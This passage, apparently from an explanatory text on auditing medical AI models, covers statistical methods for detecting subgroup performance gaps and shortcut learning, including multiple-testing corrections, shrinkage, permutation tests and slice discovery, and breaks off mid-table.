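Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show how quickly subgroups become too small. They simulated patients with 16 diseases and split them by 15 variables, such as race, income and insurance, and by three combinations of variables. This produced 78 subgroups with a median of 308 held-out patients. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Roy and colleagues say that detecting a gap of 0.05 with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, and none of the subgroups came close. (Their gap is the larger of the differences in sensitivity and in false-positive rate.)

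The figure of 8,000 is unreliable. The table it comes from gives a power of 73% at that size, and by the usual formula 80% would take about 9,500. The table also lists the minimum detectable effect, which should be the smallest gap a test can detect with 80% power. For 1,000 patients per group, this is 0.046. A test should then have more than 80% power to detect a gap of 0.05, but the same row gives 15%. The two columns are consistent only if the minimum effect was calculated with about 11 times as many usable cases as the power, possibly because the power calculation counted only positives and the other counted every patient.

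No subgroup reached 8,000 patients, which is also unsurprising because each simulated cohort had only 12,000 in total, too few for two groups of that size.

The broader conclusion that the subgroups were too small does not depend on that table. Between 17% and 38% of the simulated patients had the disease in question, so a subgroup of 308 would typically include 50 to 120 patients with the disease. That is too few for 80% power to distinguish a sensitivity of 0.80 from 0.90, even when the subgroup is compared with a much larger group of remaining patients.

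Roy and colleagues also calculated a separate minimum detectable effect for each variable, using the number of positives in its smallest subgroup. These figures do match their formula. For age, the average gap was 0.11 and not significant for any disease, but the minimum detectable effect was 0.33. They rightly refuse to call this evidence that the model treats age groups equally. For race combined with insurance, the smallest subgroup had about three positives and the minimum detectable effect was 1.02, which is larger than the maximum possible gap of 1.

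Even these figures don't predict the test results well. The gap by disability was 0.095 and its minimum detectable effect was 0.17, which implies a power of about 35%, yet the gap was significant for all 16 diseases. A power calculation is useful only if it matches the test that was run. This one probably underestimated the power, because the tests pooled three simulated cohorts and could also detect differences in the false-positive rate, which is estimated from the negative cases, and these outnumber the positives.

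Subgroups in real data also shrink as more variables are combined. Adu Bonsu had a test set of 50,650 intensive-care admissions but judged only 75% of the subgroups defined by one variable to be large enough. The share fell to 31.3% for combinations of two variables and to zero for combinations of three.

For such subgroups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting the verdict "unresolved" with the number of cases, the interval and the minimum detectable effect. Testers can then collect more cases or look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses. If they suspect a shortcut, they can get such evidence without a large subgroup by adding the proxy to images, as with the ink on moles.

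### Borrowing information from other subgroups

Statistical pooling can give better estimates without more data. Herlihy and colleagues tested it on records of diabetes patients, using a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Their test set had 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 were women. Only 620 of the women were over 80, and six of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex had fewer than 25 patients.

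The simplest form of pooling moves each subgroup's measured value towards the average of all subgroups, a step called shrinkage. In the empirical Bayes version,

estimate = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (Z − μ)

where *Z* is the subgroup's measured value, μ is the average across subgroups, σ² is the variance due to chance in that subgroup, and τ² is how much the true values vary between subgroups. Small subgroups have a large σ², so their estimates move further towards the average. The method assumes that the true values are scattered around a common average in a bell curve, with no subgroup in a class of its own.

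Herlihy and colleagues' own method, structured regression, makes more use of what the subgroups have in common. It predicts each subgroup's performance from its race, age and sex and from averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits, so elderly Hispanic women borrow information from other elderly patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. Each subgroup also has a term of its own, which allows it to differ from that prediction. The method chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

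Σ (predicted value − measured value)² / σ² + λ Σ |θ|

The second part penalises large coefficients. When λ is zero, every subgroup keeps its measured value, and when λ is very large, all subgroups get the same estimate. The researchers chose the λ that gave the best predictions on held-out data.

For subgroups of 25 patients or fewer, structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods all had much smaller average errors than measuring each subgroup separately. Structured regression also made the confidence intervals up to 20% narrower and no less reliable. The gain was modest, and the intervals for the false-negative rate remained so wide that Herlihy and colleagues called the data inconclusive rather than concluding that the groups were equal.

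Empirical Bayes can reduce the average error of subgroup estimates while increasing the error for the subgroup that matters most. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 in 31 subgroups and 0.50 in one, where the proxy it relies on is missing, and each subgroup has 20 positives. If the model finds 10 of the 20 in the bad subgroup, empirical Bayes would typically raise the estimate from 0.50 to about 0.69. With 99 good subgroups instead of 31, it would raise it to about 0.79. As the number of good subgroups grows, the method adjusts away more of the exception's low sensitivity as if it were due to chance.

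In the extreme case, shrinkage gives every subgroup the central value. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that this reduces a subgroup's expected squared error if and only if its true value lies within one standard error of the centre. In the example, the bad subgroup's true value is about 0.39 from the average, more than three times its standard error of about 0.11. The same problem arises in clinical trials, so *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) evaluates unusual subgroups separately, because their estimates are likely to be more biased.

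Pooling can hide a proxy or help to expose it, depending largely on whether someone has recorded the proxy. If the regression includes a variable for chest drains, it combines all the subgroups without drains into one estimate of how much worse the model does there, which may reveal a drop that is too uncertain to see in any single subgroup. If nobody has labelled the drains, the regression can only treat the drop as a peculiarity of whichever small subgroup contains most of the patients without drains, and it will shrink its estimate of the drop.

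## Testing many subgroups at once

Testers seldom make only one comparison, because a model might rely on a drain, a scanner, a printed marker or some combination of them. A thorough search covers many groups, and each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Statisticians call this problem multiplicity.

### How quickly the groups multiply

Suppose a test set records 20 yes-or-no attributes. Each attribute defines two groups, for a total of 40. The 190 pairs of attributes have four combinations each, which makes 760 two-way groups, and the 1,140 triples have eight each, which makes 9,120 three-way groups. Counting combinations of any number of attributes, there are about 3.5 billion groups.

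If the model has no real gaps, a tester who compares each of the 760 two-way groups with the remaining cases at the 5% level should expect 760 × 0.05 = 38 false alarms. Overlap between the groups doesn't change this average, but it makes the false alarms cluster. For example, a chance excess of errors among patients without drains will show up in many of the groups that contain those patients.

The simplest remedy, Bonferroni's correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 760 comparisons, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/760, or about 0.00007. The table shows how much harder this makes it to detect a gap when the true sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.80 and the two groups are the same size.

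| Comparisons | p-value required | Positives per group for 80% power | Power with 197 positives per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 197 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 374 | 41% |
| 760 | 0.00007 | 584 | 12% |
| 9,120 | 0.000005 | 726 | 4% |

Correcting for 760 comparisons roughly triples the number of cases needed. Going from 760 comparisons to 9,120 increases that number by only about a quarter. The shrinking group sizes are a bigger problem. Even if every attribute splits the patients evenly, a three-way group has half as many positives as a two-way group, and most attributes of interest apply to far fewer than half of patients.

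### Three corrections applied to one list

Suppose a tester has compared eight subgroups with their complements and obtained these p-values (the numbers are invented):

| Subgroup | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drain | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| Pacemaker | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| Over 80 | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
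| Portable scanner | 0.023 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| Lying down | 0.038 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| Women | 0.21 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| Night shift | 0.45 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| Weekend | 0.80 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

Without a correction, the first five would count as significant. The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and flags only the patients without a drain. It controls the familywise error rate, the chance of making even one false alarm. If none of the eight comparisons had a true gap, the chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.00625 is at most 8 × 0.00625, or 5%, however much the groups overlap.

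Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on this by testing the p-values in order from smallest to largest. The tester compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the procedure flags the drain and pacemaker groups, then stops at the over-80s.

Holm's procedure also keeps the familywise error rate at 5%. Suppose three of the eight subgroups have no real gap. At most five correct flags can come before the first false alarm, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/3. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of those three p-values to be below 0.05/3, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more. Aickin and Gensler (1996) call it "uniformly better" in *Adjusting for multiple testing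 when reporting research results*. Sutariya and Petersen use it in their toolbox for medical imaging.

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed controlling a different error, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. Their procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets each one's threshold at 0.05/8 times its rank. The tester finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. In the example, that p-value is 0.023, so the procedure flags four subgroups, including the over-80s, even though their p-value narrowly misses its own threshold.

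If no subgroup has a real gap, every flag is false, and the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate. The procedure would then flag one or more subgroups in only 5% of audits. It is more lenient than familywise control only when some gaps are real. The 5% is an average over many audits, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular set of four flags is nearly free of errors.

### Missed proxies and wasted investigations

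A false alarm in a search for shortcuts usually wastes only the time someone spends looking through the images or adding the suspected proxy to clean ones, whereas a missed proxy can harm patients. This is a good reason to tolerate some false alarms during the search and to be stricter before declaring a model safe. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) makes the same distinction by controlling the false discovery rate when flagging groups that a model may fail, and the familywise error rate when certifying groups for which the model performs adequately.

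Unfortunately, controlling the false discovery rate helps only a little when real gaps are rare. Suppose 10 of the 760 two-way groups have a real gap, and each comparison has 80% power at the uncorrected 5% level. Treating the comparisons as independent gives roughly these results:

| Method | Real gaps found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 38 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
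| Bonferroni at 5% | 1 | Fewer than 1 |

If the team can check a candidate in an afternoon by editing some images, the uncorrected list of 46 may be the most useful of the three. If each check needs a radiologist to label thousands of X-rays, checking all 46 is probably too expensive.

False alarms do more harm when developers retrain the model to remove every gap they measure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* finds that such training methods use part of the model's capacity to fit noise. The paper's method, SAFER, acts only on statistically certifiable gaps, so it can leave a real disparity in a small subgroup uncorrected.

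Overlapping groups also complicate the false discovery rate. A model that does worse without drains will tend to do worse in all 38 two-way groups that include "no drain". If the procedure flags all of them, a 10% rate allows about four false flags on unrelated groups, so the tester may have 42 flags but only one real problem. Cherian and Candès's audit of the COMPAS risk scores shows this clustering. They looked for groups of defendants whose false-positive rate was at least five percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group aged under 25. This is better read as one finding about age than as many about combinations of race, sex and age.

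### Aspirin and star signs

The classic warning about subgroups comes from *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988). The trial enrolled 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks at 417 hospitals. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo, a 23% reduction in the odds.

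The researchers then split the patients by astrological sign. Among those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin seemed slightly harmful, with a nonsignificant 9% increase in the odds of death. Among everyone else, it reduced the odds by 28% (*p* < 0.00001). According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the *Lancet*'s editors wanted a table of subgroup results, and the researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared birth signs.

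Testing the difference directly, rather than comparing a significant result with a non-significant one, would not expose the mistake here, because the published figures give a p-value below 0.01. The problem is that nobody had singled out Gemini and Libra beforehand, and there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of 12. Correcting for 66 comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0008, which the difference does not reach.

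The joke had a serious purpose, because aspirin also seemed not to work in patients with diabetes or an earlier heart attack, and doctors could easily have believed those results. Each of these differences was about as large as the astrological one. The result for patients with an earlier heart attack was implausible, though, because aspirin clearly reduced new heart attacks among them in the same trial (38 of 1,454, compared with 66 of 1,483 on placebo). The researchers concluded that the overall result was a better guide to the effect in a subgroup than the subgroup's own result.

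This advice applies only partly to model audits. Most effective drugs probably affect most patients in the same direction, but a model that has learned a shortcut can do very well when the proxy is present and fail completely when it is absent.

### Planning subgroups in advance

*Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (2025) summarizes the usual guidance for trials, which is to name a few biologically plausible subgroups beforehand and correct for the number of comparisons. In the example of sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, with 197 positives per group, power is 41% for a planned list of 20 comparisons and 12% for a search of 760. Sutariya and Petersen warn against picking subgroups after inspecting the model's performance, because the inspection is itself a large, uncounted set of comparisons.

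Testers should also choose one measure in advance, since comparing sensitivity, specificity and AUC in 760 groups makes 2,280 comparisons. In their audit of simulated patients, Roy and colleagues chose one measure beforehand, tested it with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and reported differences in AUC and calibration only descriptively.

Planning reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. In *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006) recall the PRAISE trial of amlodipine, in which the drug seemed to prevent deaths in one planned subgroup of heart-failure patients (*p* < 0.001). A second trial designed to test this found no effect. Testers also can't plan for a proxy that nobody has thought of, so they still need some way to explore.

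### Finding on one half, confirming on the other

A tester can search one half of the data freely, then test only the best candidates on the other half. Austin and colleagues demonstrated this with star signs. They randomly split Ontario's 10,674,945 adult residents in half. In the first half, for each of the 223 most common reasons for emergency hospital admission, they compared the star sign with the highest rate against the other 11 signs combined. The difference was significant for 72 diagnoses, or 32%. Because they picked the highest of 12 signs each time, chance alone would produce a significant result for about 26% of diagnoses rather than 5%.

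They then picked two diagnoses for each sign and tested these 24 associations in the second half. Only two appeared again: people born under Leo had more gastrointestinal bleeding, and Sagittarians had more broken upper arms. This is unsurprising, because 24 tests have a 71% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Neither association was significant after correcting for 24 comparisons. Confirmation on new data therefore needs a correction too, but only for the number of candidates tested there.

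Bissoto and colleagues followed this design in their study of enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They used an algorithm to find 15 subgroups in a validation set of 22,263 images, then used a separate test set of 22,281 images to compare the model's performance in each subgroup with its performance on the remaining images. Accuracy still differed significantly for 11 of the 15 subgroups after a Bonferroni correction. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce so many significant differences, although some of them may reflect how common the disease was in each subgroup.

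Splitting the test set makes gaps harder to detect, because each stage has only half the cases. Suppose a test on the full set would detect a particular gap half the time after a Bonferroni correction for 760 comparisons. If the tester instead searches one half, keeps the ten most suspicious groups and tests those on the other half with a correction for ten, a rough calculation puts the chance of detecting the gap at only about a third. When testers can list all the groups in advance, testing them on the full set with a correction may well be better. Splitting is most useful when they can't, for example when a radiologist wants to browse the errors and follow up whatever looks odd.

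All of a patient's images must go into the same half, or chance features of the first half will carry over into the second. Both halves come from the same collection, so confirming a gap in the second half rules out chance as the cause, but not the way the images were gathered.

### Shuffling the group labels

Another way to find out how much groups differ by chance is to assign images to groups at random. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small everyday photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five equally common subclasses. With the original labels, accuracy in the worst subclass was more than 30 percentage points below that of its broad class. Shuffling the subclass labels reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average.

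So about two thirds of the original variance came from real differences between kinds of image, and about one third was what random groups of that size would produce. The check doesn't identify which subclasses are really worse. To find out, a tester can shuffle the labels many times and record the largest gap each time. A real subgroup is significant after correction for the whole search if its gap exceeds the largest shuffled gap in 95% of the shuffles. This is often less strict than Bonferroni because each shuffle can keep the overlap between groups.

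The interpretation of a permutation test depends on what the tester shuffles. Roy and colleagues shuffled group labels separately among patients with and without the disease, so that a difference in prevalence would not be mistaken for a difference in performance. Sutariya and Petersen divide each gap by its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled gaps, because groups may differ in how variable their results are even when their average performance is equal. In *FairTree*, Debelak (2026) offers a permutation version of an algorithm that searches for subgroups for which a model performs poorly. It can use continuous variables such as age directly, without age bands.

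*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) audits 14 language models on 10,000 fictional Indian personas, looking for effects specific to combinations of attributes. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the researchers built a dataset that keeps each attribute's separate effect but removes any additional effect of combining them, so every combination flagged there is a false positive. With the test calibrated this way, an average of only 3.0% of subgroups showed a combination effect in the 13 open models. The researchers also changed the attributes of individual personas and compared the answers. They found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models, which the subgroup test had missed because it had too little data.

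### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A list of flags leaves out how badly the model might perform in the unflagged groups. Cherian and Candès construct a bound on performance for every group, with, say, a 95% probability that all the bounds are correct. The tester can then look at the results, pick any group and report its bound without further correction.

The method uses the bootstrap. For each resample of the test cases, the tester calculates how far each group's result moves from its original value and records only the largest movement. After many resamples, the tester takes the 95th percentile of these largest movements as an estimate of how far off the worst-estimated group is likely to be, and subtracts that amount from every group's result.

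In this simple form the method fails, because tiny groups move wildly and would dominate the maximum. Cherian and Candès therefore scale each movement according to the group's size before taking the maximum. The final lower bound is

lower bound = measured gap − *t* × *s* / *P*²

where *P* is the group's share of the test cases, *t* is the bootstrap percentile of the scaled movements, and *s* is the scaling factor. They choose *s* so that the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval, for all groups above a minimum share such as 1%. Smaller groups get much wider margins.

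They tried this on a model that outputs a range meant to include the true value 90% of the time. Using 4,000 test cases, they bounded how often the range did so in each of 1,275 overlapping intervals of an input that runs from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the model's ranges included the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

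The collection of groups can be infinite, such as all possible age ranges, provided that its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. Age ranges can pick out any subset of two patients of different ages, but they can't pick out the youngest and oldest of three without the one in between, so their VC dimension is 2. Without some limit on what counts as a group, the patients whom the model misclassified would be a group, and every imperfect model would fail.

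The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds that should all hold at once in 90% of trials did so in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% of trials with 1,600.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bootstrap with a calculation that is several orders of magnitude faster and, in the paper's simulations, comes closer to the stated confidence level. But its certificate is weaker because, like the "optimist" test, it requires only that the data fail to show a disparity, whereas Cherian and Candès require the data to show that performance is acceptable.

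### When there are too many groups to check

A model can treat groups equally on each attribute and still fail on combinations of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women or white men.

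To rule out such cases, they multiply each group's share of the population by its gap from the overall rate and require the result to stay below a limit. This must hold for every group in a rich class, such as all combinations of attributes. They prove that finding a violation is essentially equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than guessing, even when no available rule fits them perfectly.

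If a classifier accepts members of some group unusually often, group membership helps predict its decisions. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than a constant guess picks out a group with an unusual acceptance rate. The same argument applies to false-positive rates if one looks only at the negative cases. Auditing is therefore as hard as weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find a violation in a reasonable time, even when the groups are only combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

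The result concerns computing time, not the number of test cases. With *d* attributes there may be 2<sup>*d*</sup> groups, but the number of cases needed to estimate all their size-weighted gaps to within ε grows only in proportion to *d*/ε². The result is also a worst-case one, showing that some datasets are difficult, though a typical hospital's data may not be. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search for the worst group when auditing and training classifiers on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and it worked well.

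The result also matters little when testers only check short combinations, since a computer can easily check all 9,920 groups defined by up to three of 20 attributes. But the worst case does mean that a fast search can find nothing even when there is something to find, so an empty result isn't proof unless the tester has a separate reason to trust the search on that dataset.

The weighting by size may be a bigger limitation for finding shortcuts than the hardness. A gap of 50 percentage points in 1% of patients counts the same as a gap of one point in half of them. Patients whose proxy doesn't match their disease are often rare, so a model could be wrong about most of them and still pass.

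### Choosing a subgroup without splitting the data

*Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) describes data splitting as a method that needs no assumptions but loses statistical power, and several recent methods try to avoid that loss. Most come from clinical trials, which aim to find patients who benefit from a treatment. An auditor can often use the same mathematics to look for patients on whom a model makes too many errors.

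Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, start with the whole population and gradually cut parts away. The analyst may use any method, including machine learning, to decide what to remove next, but may look only at the cases already removed. The remaining cases have not influenced the shape of the region they are in, so they behave like a fresh random sample from that region, and the analyst can test them in the ordinary way. Each test uses part of the 5% error allowance, and the procedure stops at the first significant result or when the allowance runs out.

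For yes-or-no outcomes such as "the model got this case wrong", the guarantee holds at any sample size, as long as the cases are independent. In Cheng and colleagues' simulations and reanalysis of a survey experiment, their method found better subgroups than existing methods with comparable guarantees. The method returns a single region, so an auditor who suspects several unrelated shortcuts would have to combine it with something else.

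Even a correctly flagged subgroup will usually look worse than it is, because groups are more likely to be flagged when chance has lowered their measured performance. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.90 in every group and a tester makes 760 independent comparisons, with 197 positives in each group. The worst-looking group will typically seem about ten percentage points worse than its comparison group by chance alone.

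*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) corrects for this in clinical trials. The method estimates the effect in every candidate subgroup and selects one by a fixed rule. It then adds random disturbances to all the estimates together, to mimic drawing a new sample, and uses them to produce a less biased estimate for the chosen subgroup and an interval that accounts for the selection. If an algorithm proposed the candidates from the same data, the guarantee covers only the choice among those candidates, not the search that produced them.

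## Searching for subgroups that nobody has labelled

The searches described so far combine attributes that someone has recorded. If nobody has recorded which patients have a pacemaker, no combination of age, sex and scanner is likely to isolate them. Slice discovery does without such labels. An algorithm groups similar cases, and the tester checks how well the model does in each group. ("Slice" is another word for a subgroup.)

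### The procedure

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, compare nine methods, most of which follow the same steps:

1. A neural network turns each case into a vector (an embedding), so that similar cases have similar vectors. The network can be the model under test or a separate one such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Many methods then compress the vectors.
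2. A clustering algorithm groups cases whose vectors are close together. Some methods also give it the model's predictions or errors.
3. The method ranks the clusters by how badly the model does in them.
4. A person looks through the worst clusters and tries to name what their cases share.

The name is only a hypothesis, which someone still has to test on other images, as in an error audit.

The choice of cases to cluster also matters. In the invented test set of 1,000 X-rays, the drain detector was 95% accurate both on X-rays with a chest drain and on those without, so two clusters that split the X-rays perfectly by drain would show no gap in accuracy. If the tester clustered only the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, the same split would put the 475 that the model found in one cluster and the 25 that it missed in the other.

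### An early result with k-means

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried clustering as a less laborious alternative to expert lists and error audits. They applied k-means to the vectors that the last layer of the model under test produced for each case. K-means places *k* centres among the vectors, assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats these last two steps until little changes.

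The researchers clustered only the collapsed-lung cases, with *k* from 2 to 5. For each *k*, they picked the two clusters whose error rates differed most, considering only clusters of more than 100 cases, and from these pairs they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. Someone comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains, but the researchers already knew about them and did not test this.

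The same method failed on the bone and joint X-rays. The model did much better on X-rays showing implanted metal than on those showing degenerative joint disease, but the clusters did not separate the two groups. Implanted metal appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and joint disease appeared in 12% and 8%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that clustering can work only if the vectors separate the important subgroups. A network that has learned only to tell normal from abnormal may not separate different kinds of abnormality.

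### How Domino forms its groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method of the same name that clusters the cases by their embeddings, their true labels and the model's predictions all at once. It assumes that the cases come from several groups, each with its own bell-shaped cloud of vectors and its own typical labels and predictions. A simplified version without the true labels, which later medical studies used, chooses the groups that make this sum as large as possible:

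Σ<sub>i</sub> log Σ<sub>j</sub> P(group j) × P(z<sub>i</sub> | group j) × P(ŷ<sub>i</sub> | group j)<sup>γ</sup>

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the vector of case *i* and ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the model's prediction for it. The three factors are the group's size, how typical the case's appearance is for that group, and how typical the prediction is for that group. The weight γ sets how much the prediction counts.

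Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and an image's vector is ten times as probable in A as in B, but the model's prediction for it is three times as probable in B. With γ = 1, the odds are 10 to 3 that the image belongs to A. With γ = 3, the factor of 3 becomes 3³ = 27, so the odds are 27 to 10 that it belongs to B. At γ = 0, the groups depend only on appearance. At very high values, they depend almost entirely on the predictions, and the images in a group may not look alike. Raising γ therefore tends to widen the performance gaps between groups but makes the groups harder to name.

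Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a known subgroup on which the model did worse, because the subgroup was rare, because many of its labels were wrong, or because the target was correlated with something else. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of settings, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

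Domino can also suggest a name for each group, because its embeddings place images and text in the same space. It produced the exact name of the subgroup in 35% of settings. Domino did well for an automatic search, but it missed nearly two thirds of the subgroups. The test was also fairly lenient, since it used only the ten images that best represented each discovered group.

### Two planted artefacts

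Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied the simplified version to medical images. To start with a case where they knew the right answer, they added two artefacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag in the bottom left corner and a pattern of bright vertical lines, and trained a model to detect enlarged hearts. In the training images, each artefact appeared in 60%, 70% or 80% of the positives, depending on the experiment, and in 40%, 30% or 20% of the negatives. In the test images, both artefacts were equally common among positives and negatives.

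The researchers then treated only the lines as labelled. Splitting the test set by the lines showed a gap that grew with the strength of the association, but missed a much larger gap caused by the tag. They also ran the search with neither artefact labelled, using 15 groups. Groups where most images shared the same combination of artefacts had about the same accuracy as the true subgroups.

This was a relatively easy test. Even at the strongest setting, the tag and the label disagreed in one image out of five, compared with one out of 20 in the invented drain example. A general-purpose image network is also likely to encode a feature like a printed tag.

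To choose γ, the researchers tracked the gap between the best and worst groups, along with the groups' purity, which is roughly the share of a group's images that have its most common attribute. As γ rose, the gap widened before purity fell. They chose the value just before purity fell sharply, which was 10 for the X-rays and 50 for a set of skin lesion images.

They then searched ordinary images without planted artefacts, forming the groups on validation images and measuring accuracy on separate test images. In the chest X-rays, the search repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups had about 90%. No group defined by recorded attributes such as age and sex had accuracy that low. Among the skin lesions, the search found a group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was 5% accurate.

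The comparison with recorded attributes was somewhat unfair. Each image belongs to one group by sex, another by age, and so on, and the researchers assigned it the average accuracy of all those groups. Averaging would partly hide very low accuracy in any one of them.

### What random groups would show

Fifteen groups will also have a larger gap between best and worst than two groups, even if an algorithm assigns the images at random. For *k* random groups of *n* images each and an overall accuracy of *p*, the expected gap is about

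d<sub>k</sub> × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where d<sub>k</sub> is the expected distance between the highest and lowest of *k* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.13 for two groups and 3.47 for 15. With the 22,281 test X-rays and an overall accuracy of 87%, the formula gives these gaps:

| Random groups | Images per group | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,140 | 0.4 points |
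| 5 | 4,456 | 1.2 points |
| 15 | 1,485 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 446 | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 223 | 11 points |

The calculation treats every image as independent, so the true figures are somewhat higher if patients have several images each.

The 2025 paper did not compare its groups with random ones. Its reviewers asked how many images each group contained and pointed out that there were no significance tests. Bissoto and colleagues replied that they would run the tests in later work.

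Bissoto and colleagues' follow-up study of enlarged hearts, published in October 2026, makes the comparison possible. They tested 15 discovered groups on separate images. The groups contained between 223 and 4,354 images, and the model's accuracy on them ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, a gap of 31 points. Even if all 15 groups had been as small as the smallest, assigning images at random would have produced a gap of only about 8 points, so chance explains little of the difference. Across the groups defined by recorded attributes, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

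### Groups that follow the model's predictions

The search used the model's own predictions to form the groups, which explains the largest gaps better than chance does. The worst group in the follow-up had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, so the model had called nearly every image in it positive. Accuracy in such a group is roughly the share of images that really show an enlarged heart, here 61%.

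The model's overall accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that roughly 58% of all the images it called positive showed an enlarged heart. Its positive predictions were therefore about as reliable in its worst subgroup as anywhere else. The search had mostly picked out positive predictions, which are less reliable than negative ones for this model.

Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in how common the disease is can't fully explain the gaps between groups, because sensitivity and specificity also differed. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. It differed significantly from that of the remaining images in 7 of the 15 groups, and specificity did so in 10. But if an algorithm groups positive predictions together, that group's sensitivity will be close to 1 and its specificity close to 0, whatever the images show. Using separate test images doesn't solve this, because the model's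 prediction for each test image helps decide its group.

The skin-lesion group from 2025 probably has the same explanation. With 5% accuracy on 738 lesions, the model must have classified at least 680 of the 721 harmless ones as malignant. A useful screening model could also produce such a group. If one lesion in 1,000 is malignant, a model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity is wrong about 96% of the lesions it flags.

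Other images that received similar predictions would be a better baseline than random groups. If the model makes more errors in a discovered group than on those images, the appearance shared by the group's images probably matters. Testers could also set γ to zero, so that only appearance determines the groups.

One group in the follow-up looks more informative. The model had an accuracy and specificity of 0.76 on it, compared with 0.94 on the whole test set, and the researchers kept seeing pacemakers in the group's images. They repeated the search with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, and again found that the model performed poorly on a group with many pacemakers.

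They then retrained the model to do better on the pacemaker group, without using any pacemaker labels, and tested it on images that other researchers had labelled for pacemakers. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The design clearly separates discovery from confirmation, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the 3.2-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

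### Whether people can name what a group shares

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested the last step of slice discovery on 15 computer science students. The model recognised objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and, for each group, described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. Some groups came from Domino, some came from another method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students did not know which were which.

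The researchers then looked for more photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
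|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
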